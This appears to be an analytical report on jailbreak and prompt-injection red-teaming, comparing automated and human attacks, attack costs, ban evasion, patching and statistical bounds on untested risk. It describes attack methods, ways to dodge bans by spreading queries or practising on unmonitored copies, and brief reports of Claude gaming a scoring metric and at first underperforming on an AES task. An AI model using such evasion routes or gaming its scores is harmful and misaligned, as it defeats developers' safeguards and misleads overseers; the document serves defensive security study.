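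Successful manual attacks were faster than automated ones, with a median solution time of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6. (The paper's headline figure is "5.2×" faster, but these medians give a ratio of nearly eight.) But as Mulla and colleagues point out, the manual successes include more of the easy puzzles, since people rarely write a script for a puzzle they can solve in a minute. Their first labelling rule adds to this skew by counting any session of ten or fewer requests as manual.

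The comparison of success rates has the opposite problem. People who can write an attack script are probably more skilled and determined than the average player, so some of the 22-point gap must be due to those traits rather than to automation. Results on individual puzzles are mixed. On one puzzle that 33 people tried, 9 of the roughly 16 who automated succeeded, while nobody succeeded by hand. On the hardest puzzle, which received 55,201 attempts, the success rate was 6% with automation, apparently representing a single player, and 4% without it.

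### Stronger attackers against a model that stays the same

An attacking program can improve without anyone rewriting it, because its owner can replace the language model inside it with a newer one. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They trained 22 open-weight models not to refuse and used them to attack 29 targets, including closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, for a total of more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Each attacker used up to four known methods that imitate human persuasion, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests. Each pair's score is its best method's ASR@25, the share of requests for which an attack succeeded within 25 attempts.

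As a measure of general ability, they used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score. Against any one target, success followed an S-shaped curve that depended on the difference between the two scores:

logit(ASR@25) = k × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] + b

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. The median values across most of the targets were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. Some invented scores show how the formula behaves.

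| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted ASR@25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 9% |
| 70% | 70% | 31% |
| 80% | 70% | 54% |
| 90% | 70% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 31% |
| 90% | 97% | 5% |

The first four rows all use the same target model. A developer who tested it against the first attacker would have reported 9%, but the figure would rise to 82% once attackers had access to the fourth. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open-weight model comes out. Hours are also an unstable measure of red-team effort, because an hour will achieve more with next year's attacking model than with this year's.

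The last three rows instead keep the attacker fixed while the targets improve. Panfilov and colleagues apply this to people, assigning a human red-teamer an exam score of 89.8% and forecasting that human attacks will become less and less effective as models pass that level. This is the weakest part of the paper, since a multiple-choice score is a poor measure of someone's talent for jailbreaking. People also carry what they learn from one request to the next, as the researchers concede, and the best human red-teamers now use programs themselves.

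The curve for automated attackers has better support but also exceptions. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training, so a developer's choices can outweigh general ability. A new attack method can shift the whole curve, and a model specially trained to attack may be much more dangerous than its exam score suggests. The formula is also sensitive to small changes near the top of the scale. When the attacker scores 90%, raising the target's score from 90% to 92% lowers the predicted attack success rate from 31% to 23%.

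Panfilov and colleagues found a close relation between a target's score and its worst result (R² = 0.83), though that figure excludes the four Llama models. In the 2025 contest on AI agents, capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The difference may reflect the range of models tested. Panfilov and colleagues' targets ranged from a model with a billion parameters to OpenAI's o3, while the contest compared about twenty leading models, and a trend that is strong over a wide range can be nearly invisible over a narrow one.

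### A small attacker against leading models

Attacker models much weaker than their targets still sometimes succeed. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence used open-weight attackers of 32 and 27 billion parameters, running on its own machines, against three of Anthropic's models. The test set had 7,826 harmful requests, and an attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models from different companies agreed. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded. One attempt is usually a complete run of the attack on one request.

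| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search that learns from replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting of one prompt (incomplete runs) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

The fixed disguises almost never worked in nearly 47,000 attempts per model, while attacks that adapted to the replies succeeded much more often. More than half of the search attack's successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at the first step. The study concludes that further steps help an attacker little, but its search was only three steps deep, which is a short test of persistence.

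Of the three models, the newest, Fable 5.1, did worst on the two attacks that all of them faced. Those attacks succeeded 8.19% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 2.72% against Fable 5. The difference is partly because Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of the attempts. Among attempts that drew a reply, search succeeded at fairly similar rates (9.7% for Fable 5, 12.1% for Fable 5.1), but persuasion still succeeded far less often against Fable 5 (0.7%) than against Fable 5.1 (9.5%). The attacking model also changed between the two rounds, and Panfilov and colleagues' results suggest that this alone could change the success rates. But it probably doesn't explain why the rate rose more than tenfold for persuasion and much less for search.

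The requests ranged from insulting speech to malware, so these rates don't show how often the most dangerous requests succeeded. On cybersecurity, where Anthropic gave the Fable models extra safeguards, the two attacks together succeeded in 0.28% of attempts on Fable 5 and 1.17% on Fable 5.1, compared with 9.24% on Opus 4.8. The study didn't model the filters and monitoring of a full product, which would lower the rates further. The institute abandoned one type of attack on Fable 5.1 when the credit for it ran out, so a limited budget can end an automated test much as a deadline ends a human one.

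### Programs that invent and learn attacks

UK AISI's attack took people months of research before any program could run it. *Claudini* (2026) automates part of this kind of research. Coding agents, mostly Claude Opus 4.6, were given more than 30 published attack algorithms and a fixed compute budget, then repeatedly wrote a new algorithm, tested it and read the results.

After 100 rounds, the best of these algorithms got 80% of 40 new requests about weapons of mass destruction past GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight filter model from OpenAI, compared with 47.5% for the best published algorithm. The agents also developed algorithms on small, unrelated models, and those algorithms succeeded in all 50 prompt-injection tests against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks. Existing algorithms reached 82%, even after automatic tuning. Those tests only required the attacker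 to make the model write one particular word, so the 100% success rate is less alarming than it sounds.

The agents mostly combined and tuned existing ideas, and they did much worse without the library. In one run, Claude ran out of legitimate improvements and started gaming the scoring, which lowered the reported loss but didn't help on new targets. *Claudini* therefore shows that computing time can replace the many research hours spent trying combinations and settings, but not that agents can replace the team behind an attack like UK AISI's. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 did about as well as Opus 4.6, so an attacker wouldn't need an AI company's permission to do the same. *Claudini* recommends this kind of search as the minimum that any new defence should survive.

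OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that learned prompt injection by playing against a group of defending models, with each side rewarded at the other's expense. Its training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs of that kind. On a copy of an earlier contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red broke 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts each side had, so the difference could partly reflect persistence. GPT-Red also beat an ordinary GPT-5.5 that was told to attack but had no special training, which supports the warning that exam scores miss trained attackers.

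In another test, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. An attacker who can build a good enough copy of the target can make most of their attempts on the copy, where no defender is watching. The number of suspicious requests that reach the real system may then be a poor measure of the effort behind the attack.

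### What access the attacks needed

These attackers had different privileges, and some results would be harder for an outsider to repeat.

| Work | Access to the target | Account bans |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Only whether the classifier blocked each input | Accounts exempt from bans |
| *Claudini* | Full model weights | No obstacle, since the attacker runs the model |
| OpenAI's GPT-Red | Replies, plus a simulated copy of the vending agent | No obstacle in internal tests |
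| Panfilov and colleagues | Replies only | No exemption reported |
| *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface* | Replies through the ordinary programming interface | No exemption reported |

UK AISI says that its attack would probably have got a standard account banned for repeated flags. An attacker would have to spread the queries over many accounts or find a method that triggers fewer flags, so $330 is a lower limit on the real cost. *Claudini* needs the target's weights, so it can't be used directly on closed models, but every open-weight model and filter is exposed. The last two studies also depended on open weights, but for the attacking model, because both used attackers without working refusals, which a closed model's owner wouldn't normally supply.

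### Two cases from ordinary security

Cryptographers already rely on the absence of successful attacks as evidence of security, and they give experts years to look for them. HAWK, a candidate for a new American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview then found a serious attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000 in usage costs. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the work needed to recover a key from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack, but HAWK's designers withdrew it because regaining its intended strength would have meant doubling its key sizes, losing much of its appeal.

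The researcher who worked with Claude knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography, and gave mostly practical advice. One of Claude's agents rejected the central idea as infeasible before a second agent made it work. Human researchers can miss ideas in much the same way, but here the mistake delayed the work by an hour or a day rather than a review round.

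HAWK was under review for two years, but nobody seems to have counted the hours experts spent on it. Anthropic also published its strongest results without saying how many other schemes had held up against similar effort. Even so, a search costing less than many annual salaries found a flaw that the reviewers had every reason to look for and had missed.

A second result from the same project shows how easily an automated search can stop too soon. Anthropic asked Claude to improve the best attacks on weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. At first Claude wouldn't seriously try, and reported that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". After a researcher insisted on original ideas, it worked for several more days and made the best attack on one weakened version 200 to 800 times faster. The full cipher is unaffected. Anyone who had accepted the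 first answer would have recorded a barely started attempt as a failed attack by one of the world's strongest models.

Claude found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Jailbreaks are easier to check because programs can grade most answers, though these programs make mistakes too.

The other case is a simulated computer network, the hardest that UK AISI has built for testing hacking ability. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network, which has stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ones. Its designers did not deliberately plant a route through it, and Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that they expected it to hold "for a lot longer". GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, but both Astra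 models later got through in every completed run.

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the network in all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The conditions favored the model because a setup error gave it a head start, no security team was watching, and the institute had switched off its cyber safeguards. The improvement between models is the most useful finding for understanding the effort gap. Anyone who had judged the network by the attempts of GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, would have called it secure a few months before a newer model could hack it.

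### Defenders can automate too

Automation doesn't have to favour attackers. Anthropic found the weakness in HAWK before HAWK was deployed, and *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026), written for the security company Entrust, calls the episode encouraging for that reason. Similarly, a developer can attack its own model before anyone else has access, usually with more computing power than an outsider, and train the next version on whatever it finds.

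GPT-Red is the best evidence that training on automated attacks works. It could break nearly every OpenAI model up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections still work on GPT-5.6 Sol. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new type of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but now succeeds less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability and no increase in needless refusals. Human testers who broke 13% of scenarios could not have supplied that many attacks to train on.

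The 0.05% figure comes from a test that favored the defender. GPT-Red had finished training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks, and a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test. OpenAI says that as it continued to scale up this kind of training, it found new threats that could break existing models. Other attacks also did better against GPT-5.6. On the indirect injection benchmark that Anthropic used, 15 attempts were enough to break a fifth of the scenarios. Indirect injection is a different task, so the two results are compatible, but the 0.05% doesn't apply to every way of attacking the model.

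GPT-Red's training also concentrated on prompt injection. OpenAI ran a separate automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, but UK AISI's testers still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity. A developer's automation closes the effort gap for the kinds of attack it searches for, but may leave the model nearly as vulnerable to other kinds as before.

Some of the response has to come from outside the model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI worked on safeguards that take several conversations into account, which is closer to what UK AISI recommended against its own automated attack than a better single-message filter would be. Developers can also keep looking for weaknesses after release. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated red-teaming of the company's browser agent, which helps OpenAI patch weaknesses before criminals use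 them. Such patching only protects models that the developer still hosts. A downloaded open-weight model keeps the safety training it had at release, even as attackers improve.

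## How much effort do real attackers spend, and what slows them?

Most of the attackers measured so far were researchers, contest entrants or programs that researchers had built. People who want to do harm may instead give up after a few refusals or switch to another model. If they persist, they face bans and patches that laboratory tests usually leave out. The effort gap is less dangerous if few real attackers use the extra time they have.

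### What real misusers have done

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) cites misuse by lone attackers, a terrorist group and a state. The cases include a Green Beret's use of AI to plan the explosion of a Cybertruck in Las Vegas, Boko Haram's use of leading models in combat and daily operations, and a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic reported disrupting in 2025. The paper's source on mass shootings is a news story about claims in a Florida lawsuit, which are still allegations.

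These misusers range from one man to a government, so no single level of skill describes them. Their persistence is harder to judge because Timm and colleagues don't report the hours or attempts for any case, or whether the models refused at first. Someone who gets useful answers to ordinary-sounding questions doesn't need to persist.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI predicts that someone refused by one model will probably try several others until they settle for something less severe, attract attention or find a model that complies. This seems plausible, but FAR.AI offers no data to support it.

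AI companies also publish threat reports about misusers they have caught. Unlike contests, these reports describe real attackers, but they leave out misusers who weren't caught, so they can overstate or understate how much effort attackers typically spend. Suppose that 900 casual misusers each set off a safeguard five times, that 100 persistent ones each set it off 200 times, and that each alarm has a 1% chance of leading to an investigation. The company will catch about 5% of the casual group and 87% of the persistent one. Persistent misusers will make up two thirds of the cases in its report, although they are only a tenth of all misusers.

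Skill has the opposite effect. An attacker who practises on a copy of the target and sets off one alarm on the real system has a 1% chance of being caught, and one whose jailbreak sets off no alarms has almost no chance of being caught. A company's report would therefore be full of clumsy, persistent attackers whether or not quieter, more skilled ones were also at work. The length of a reported campaign is also hard to interpret. If the company banned the attacker after three days, those three days measure how quickly the company acted, and the attacker might otherwise have continued for months.

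It has not been established that criminals are persistent, but assuming they are is a cautious choice for a safety test. The assumption makes sense where one successful attack could kill many people, because a single patient attacker could carry it out.

### The price of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 measures how much effort a persistent attacker would need. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play framings and text encodings, mostly from public sources. A program combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. The team first tried each attack on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Attacks that worked on at least half of a domain's requests were tried on 24 new ones, and those that passed this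 second round were tried on all 72. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
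| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Skill made a large difference on the two weak models. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. An attacker with the expert's judgment could expect to succeed within two or three tries.

The $58 and $278 are total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker would spend to find and confirm a first jailbreak in a chosen domain, accounting for the many jailbreaks that are near-copies. The estimates are $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in domains where random search had found jailbreaks. An attacker who skipped the quick first screen and tested every candidate fully would pay roughly 5 to 11 times as much. The models ranked the same under every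 setting the team tried.

FAR.AI's announcement says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. This is an overstatement by the leaderboard's own 75% standard, because neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on that model.

The figure of about $14,000 is a statistical estimate, not a budget that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood. After 1,000 random attacks without a success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker drawing from the same pool would need about 333 attacks on average, which would cost about $14,000. Timm and colleagues give the same figure for biology on the two weaker models, so it reflects the size of the search more than the strength of any one safeguard.

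The team also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which it said cost too much to run across so many combinations. These attacks are the most likely to succeed against a strong model. UK AISI's automated attack on an earlier Anthropic safeguard used about $330 of queries. Its testers also found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests on GPT-5.6, though they had privileged access. The "over $14,000" figure therefore applies to an attacker who keeps recombining known tricks without learning from the target's replies.

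Three of the four companies have since released newer models. Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attempt breaks Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards on biological misuse at 6.2%. That figure can't be converted into a price for a universal jailbreak, so it doesn't show whether Google's newer model costs more to break.

### Bans, identity checks and rate limits

FAR.AI's prices cover the use of the models and nothing else. They leave out the attacker's working time, the cost of building the toolkit and the cost of replacing lost accounts. UK AISI counts detecting and banning malicious users among the safeguards that companies use, yet its own automated attack ran on accounts exempt from bans. A simple formula shows how much that exemption could matter:

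expected cost = N × c + A × (1 + N × f × b)

An attacker makes N attempts at a price of c each. A fraction f of the attempts raises a flag, and each flag leads to a ban with probability b. The attacker buys one account at the start and another after each ban, at a price of A per account.

For the $330 attack, N was 660,000 and c was $0.0005. The table assumes that half of the attempts raised a flag, and its ban rates and account prices are also invented.

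| Chance of a ban per flag | Price of an account | Accounts needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Free | 1 | $330 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5 | 34 | $500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 | 331 | About $2,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $5 | 3,301 | About $17,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $100 | 3,301 | About $330,000 |

The same attack costs a thousand times as much in the last row as in the first, although the model and its filters are the same in both. A developer could replace the invented numbers with real ones from its enforcement records, which would make results from exempt accounts much easier to interpret.

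Bans are far less effective against attackers who need few attempts. Under the harshest conditions in the table, an expert who sends 200 messages and has half of them flagged would lose one account on average and spend about $200. Bans therefore give attackers a reason to replace blind automation with skill, or with practice on an unmonitored copy.

Identity checks raise A. They also make it harder for a banned person to come back, because the developer can recognize the same documents or payment details. An attacker may still use a stolen or borrowed identity, and A is then the price of getting it.

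Rate limits mostly add time to an attack, though a person typing by hand may never reach them. With a limit of 1,000 messages a day, one account would need 660 days to send 660,000 messages. An attacker who wanted to finish in a week would need about 94 accounts at once, and identity checks make each of those accounts more expensive.

If the developer detects repeated probing, b depends on the account's history. Suppose the developer closes an account at its tenth flag. The automated attack, with 330,000 flags, would use up 33,000 accounts, which would cost $165,000 at $5 each. The expert, with 100 flags, would need ten or eleven accounts. But an attacker who stops at nine flags per account avoids bans entirely, so the rule works best when accounts are expensive or the developer can link them.

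False alarms make it impractical for a developer to ban people at the first flag. The latest version of Anthropic's classifiers refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If false alarms fell at random, someone who sent 1,000 harmless messages would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal, but would almost never lose the account under a limit of ten flags. In practice, false alarms probably fall mostly on biologists and security researchers, who would need some way to appeal or prove who they are.

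### What a patch does to a working jailbreak

Bans make jailbreaks harder to find, while a patch can disable one the attacker has already found. If a jailbreak takes D hours to find and works for w days, the attacker spends D ÷ w hours for each day of access. If it takes seven hours to find, the attacker spends seven hours per day of access when it is patched after one day, but only six minutes when it is patched after 70 days.

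*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a defender can block six kinds of jailbreak after seeing as few as one successful example of each. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations per kind, and the defence used them to adapt. The best of five methods retrained a filter that reads the user's input. On average over three models, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for further attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% for variants the filter hadn't seen, with only a small increase in refusals of harmless requests. Across both groups, the retrained filter let through about 12% of attacks without the imitations and about 1.3% with them.

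If a jailbreak worked once in ten attempts, a patch that cut its success rate by 93.6% would make it work about once in 156. A person might spend an afternoon making 156 attempts, but at the automated attack's query price they would cost eight cents. A patch therefore slows an automated attacker very little unless the extra failures could also get the attacker banned.

Peng and colleagues designed their unseen variants in advance, for example by switching to a different cipher, and didn't let an attacker study the patched filter and respond. They warn that someone who knows how the patching works may be able to exploit it. Adaptive attackers defeated 12 published defences, which suggests taking that warning seriously. The models and the filter also date from 2024 or earlier. The results are good evidence that one example can be enough to block close variants of a known attack, but weaker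 evidence about how long the block would last.

Someone also has to notice a jailbreak before the developer can patch it. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognize harmful answers after sending them, even if it can't do so beforehand. They add that rapid patching suits cases where misuse takes many exchanges or each failure does limited harm. If one answer can do serious damage, the patch comes too late to prevent it.

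Outsiders can help by reporting what they find, but companies don't always make this easy. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. He leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, but he says companies still dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. Some fixes come faster. Anthropic had a new classifier for the Amazon technique within about two and a half weeks, but a government order had already taken the model offline.

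### Can defence outspend attack?

Developers have far more computing power than most attackers, so they might hope to win by using more of it. Gleave has worked on this kind of robustness for a decade and was fairly pessimistic until recently, according to the introduction to his interview in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

One way to spend the money is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly attacks its own model and trains it on the attacks. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, did this for open models of many sizes, up to about 12 billion parameters. Most of the models were classifiers that sorted text, for example into spam and ordinary email, and the main attack was GCG, which adds an optimized string to the text. Howe and colleagues then worked out how much computing power an attacker would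 need to flip 2% of the model's correct answers. For a model of a given size, the relation was roughly

attack compute needed = C × (defence compute)^s

where C is a constant and s was below 1 for every size they studied. If s were 0.5, which is an invented value, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much. When both sides double their spending, the attacker gains.

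Adversarial training still helped the defender a lot at first. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of the computing power of the model's original training had succeeded half the time, and a small amount of adversarial training cut this to under 10%. The whole curve also moved in the defender's favour as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large models could eventually take more computing power to attack than to defend, although this requires a trend seen in fairly small models to hold for much larger ones.

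The exponent s also doesn't account for how spending is divided between developers and attackers. A developer trains a model once and benefits against every attacker, while each attacker pays for their own search unless someone shares a result. A company with a budget thousands of times larger than an attacker's could stay ahead for a long time even with s well below 1.

More worryingly, the training gave less protection against attacks that the defender didn't expect. The models had trained against attack strings at the end of the text. Larger models kept most of that protection when the strings appeared slightly earlier, but none of the models reliably resisted strings at the very beginning. Extra defensive effort helps most against attacks that resemble the ones in training, and attackers can choose different ones.

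The other way to use computing power is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without training them against the attacks. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as doing arithmetic while ignoring planted instructions, the attack success rate usually fell towards zero as the models reasoned more. On requests for help with misuse, more reasoning made little difference. An automated attacker given up to 25 tries generally needed only a few, often because it found an innocent wording that the model's policy allowed.

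Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the policy rather than a failure of robustness. They have a point, since a model that follows its policy has done what its developer asked. But an attacker who gets the information they wanted through an innocent question has still succeeded.

Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, then tried those prompts at the other levels.

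| Reasoning level | Prompts from other levels that worked | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 36% | 11.0 |
| Second | 30% | 16.8 |
| Third | 21% | 15.6 |
| Fourth | 20% | 15.9 |
| Highest | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest level took about twice as many attempts as the lowest (23 versus 11). With 20 successes per level, the small differences between the middle levels could easily be due to chance. The extra attempts might discourage someone who was only curious, but they would hardly delay a determined person and would make no practical difference to an automated program.

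Later work found that the benefit of longer reasoning depends on the setting. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the benefit for smaller open models, but found that longer reasoning makes a model less robust when the attacker can see the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust. If so, extra reasoning will widen the gap between well-defended models and weak ones, and developers can't use it to make up for skipping the earlier training.

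Unlike training, reasoning also costs the developer money on every message. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, the developer pays for 10,000 longer answers to resist one attempt. But longer reasoning improves ordinary answers too, so customers may want it anyway. The developer can also reduce the cost by using a cheap filter to pick out suspicious messages for extra checking, as OpenAI's two-stage classifiers do.

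### Turning to another model

An attacker who finds one model too expensive can use a different one. Staying with the stronger model makes sense only if

extra value of its help > extra cost of breaking it

Of the four models FAR.AI tested, someone who wanted help with chemical weapons and had no preference among models would choose Grok 4.5, which costs an estimated $102 to jailbreak, over Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost more than $14,000. Further improving the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't affect that person. For biology, random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four, so the same person would have a reason to look for an open-weight model.

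Open weights remove nearly every obstacle described in this section. Nobody can see the attempts or ban the attacker, so A and b in the cost formula are both zero and the attacker pays only for computing.

FAR.AI's own researchers took this route. To build the leaderboard, they used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write harmful requests and sample answers. They also used open-weight models to rate the requests, because closed models often refused. Although they are among the best jailbreakers, they found it easier for this work to switch models than to persist. Less skilled people could do the same, since *Security Stress Test* had already found that a public jailbreak worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro without modification.

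How much an attacker loses by switching from a closed model to an open one depends on the task. UK AISI's trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, put open models four to eight months behind closed ones. A model that far behind may be adequate for writing fraudulent emails, but it is a poorer substitute for finding new software flaws, because models have recently improved a lot at that task within a few months.

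UK AISI argues that strong safeguards on the best models are still worth having because they create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous capability before it becomes easy for everyone to misuse. Software companies could use those months to fix flaws, for example. The buffer shrinks if open models catch up faster or if any closed model of similar ability has weak safeguards.

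Switching to older or open models also changes who keeps attacking the best-defended ones. People who would be satisfied with an older model have little reason to stay. Those who remain either need the newest abilities or want the prize money or reputation for breaking a hard target, and they are probably more skilled and patient than the average misuser. A red team for such a model should therefore plan for patient specialists even if most misusers give up quickly. The developer's records can't show how many people gave up and how many moved to an open model, because they don't distinguish between the two.

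## What does a test that found nothing prove?

When a red team spends its whole budget without finding a universal jailbreak, the developer has some evidence that the model is hard to break. But patient specialists may later spend far more effort than the team did, so the developer also needs to know how much effort the model could withstand. Statisticians have a standard way to estimate this, though it depends on assumptions that don't fit attackers well.

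### The rule of three

Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that what happens in one hour doesn't affect the next. The chance of finding none in T hours is

P(no success in T hours) = e^(−λT)

If λ were high, an empty result would be very unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of λ at which testers would come back with nothing only 5% of the time. Solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, or about 3, so

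95% upper bound on λ ≈ 3 ÷ T

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of this rule when many were reporting keyhole operations without any deaths or complications. If none of n patients has a complication, and n is over 30, the risk could still be as high as 3/n. FAR.AI used the same calculation, with attacks in place of patients, to get its figure of "over $14,000" for a jailbreak of Fable 5.

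For a test of 3,000 hours, the upper bound is 0.001 per hour, or one jailbreak per 1,000 hours on average. At that rate, attackers would have a 26% chance of at least one success in 300 further hours (1 − e^(−0.3)) and a 95% chance in 3,000 (1 − e^(−3)). So the test can't rule out, at the usual level of confidence, a 95% chance that the same effort again would break the model. Even if Anthropic had used identical systems in its 3,000-hour closed bounty and its public demonstration, attackers' success in the demonstration wouldn't have contradicted the failure in the bounty.

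These percentages are worst cases, and the true rate may be far lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose a red team spends 600 hours on each of five kinds of misuse and finds nothing. Each bound is 0.005 per hour, but if all five true rates were that high, the chance of five empty results would be only about 3 in 10 million, so adding up the bounds would greatly exaggerate the total risk.

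The bound also depends on whether we count hours or people. The closed bounty had 183 active participants, so counting people gives a bound of 3/183, or 1.6%, on the share of similar people who would succeed. A crowd of 339 could then include five or six who would. The two bounds differ because one person's hours aren't independent. Someone who lacks the necessary idea may fail for 26 hours and then for another 260.

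### Starting from a prior belief

Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) addresses the same problem in software for aircraft and industrial plants. They preferred a Bayesian calculation because it gives the probability of future failure directly, not just a bound on the failure rate.

They describe the observer's belief about λ before the test with a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). An empty test of T hours multiplies this by e^(−λT), which simply replaces b with b + T. Averaging e^(−λH) over the updated belief gives

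P(no success in H further hours) = [(b + T) ÷ (b + T + H)]^a

The number b works like hours of testing already done. Setting it to zero leaves

P(no success in H further hours) = [T ÷ (T + H)]^a

The number a sets the shape of the prior. At a = 1, every rate is equally plausible before testing, and the formula becomes T ÷ (T + H). A model that has survived T hours then has an even chance of surviving T more. A smaller a puts more weight on rates close to zero, and a larger a puts more on high rates. The table gives the chance of at least one later success after 3,000 hours without a success.

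| Further hours | a = 0.1 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 | Rate at the 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.9% | 5% | 9% | 17% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 7% | 29% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 30,000 | 21% | 70% | 91% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

The test result is the same in every column, but the chance of a break in the next 3,000 hours ranges from 7% to 75% depending on the value of a. Anyone who reports such a figure should say which prior they used and why. Until at least October 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so a prior that made such jailbreaks very unlikely would be hard to defend.

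For large H, the chance of no success shrinks roughly as H^(−a), much more slowly than the exponential decay for a single known rate. As with repeated attempts on many requests, this is because the longer a model goes without a successful attack, the more likely it is to have a low rate.

A strong claim needs either a very long test or a strong prior. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before starting. With a = 1, a model that survived 3,000 hours has only a 3% chance of surviving another 100,000, so a developer who claims it will is relying almost entirely on other evidence.

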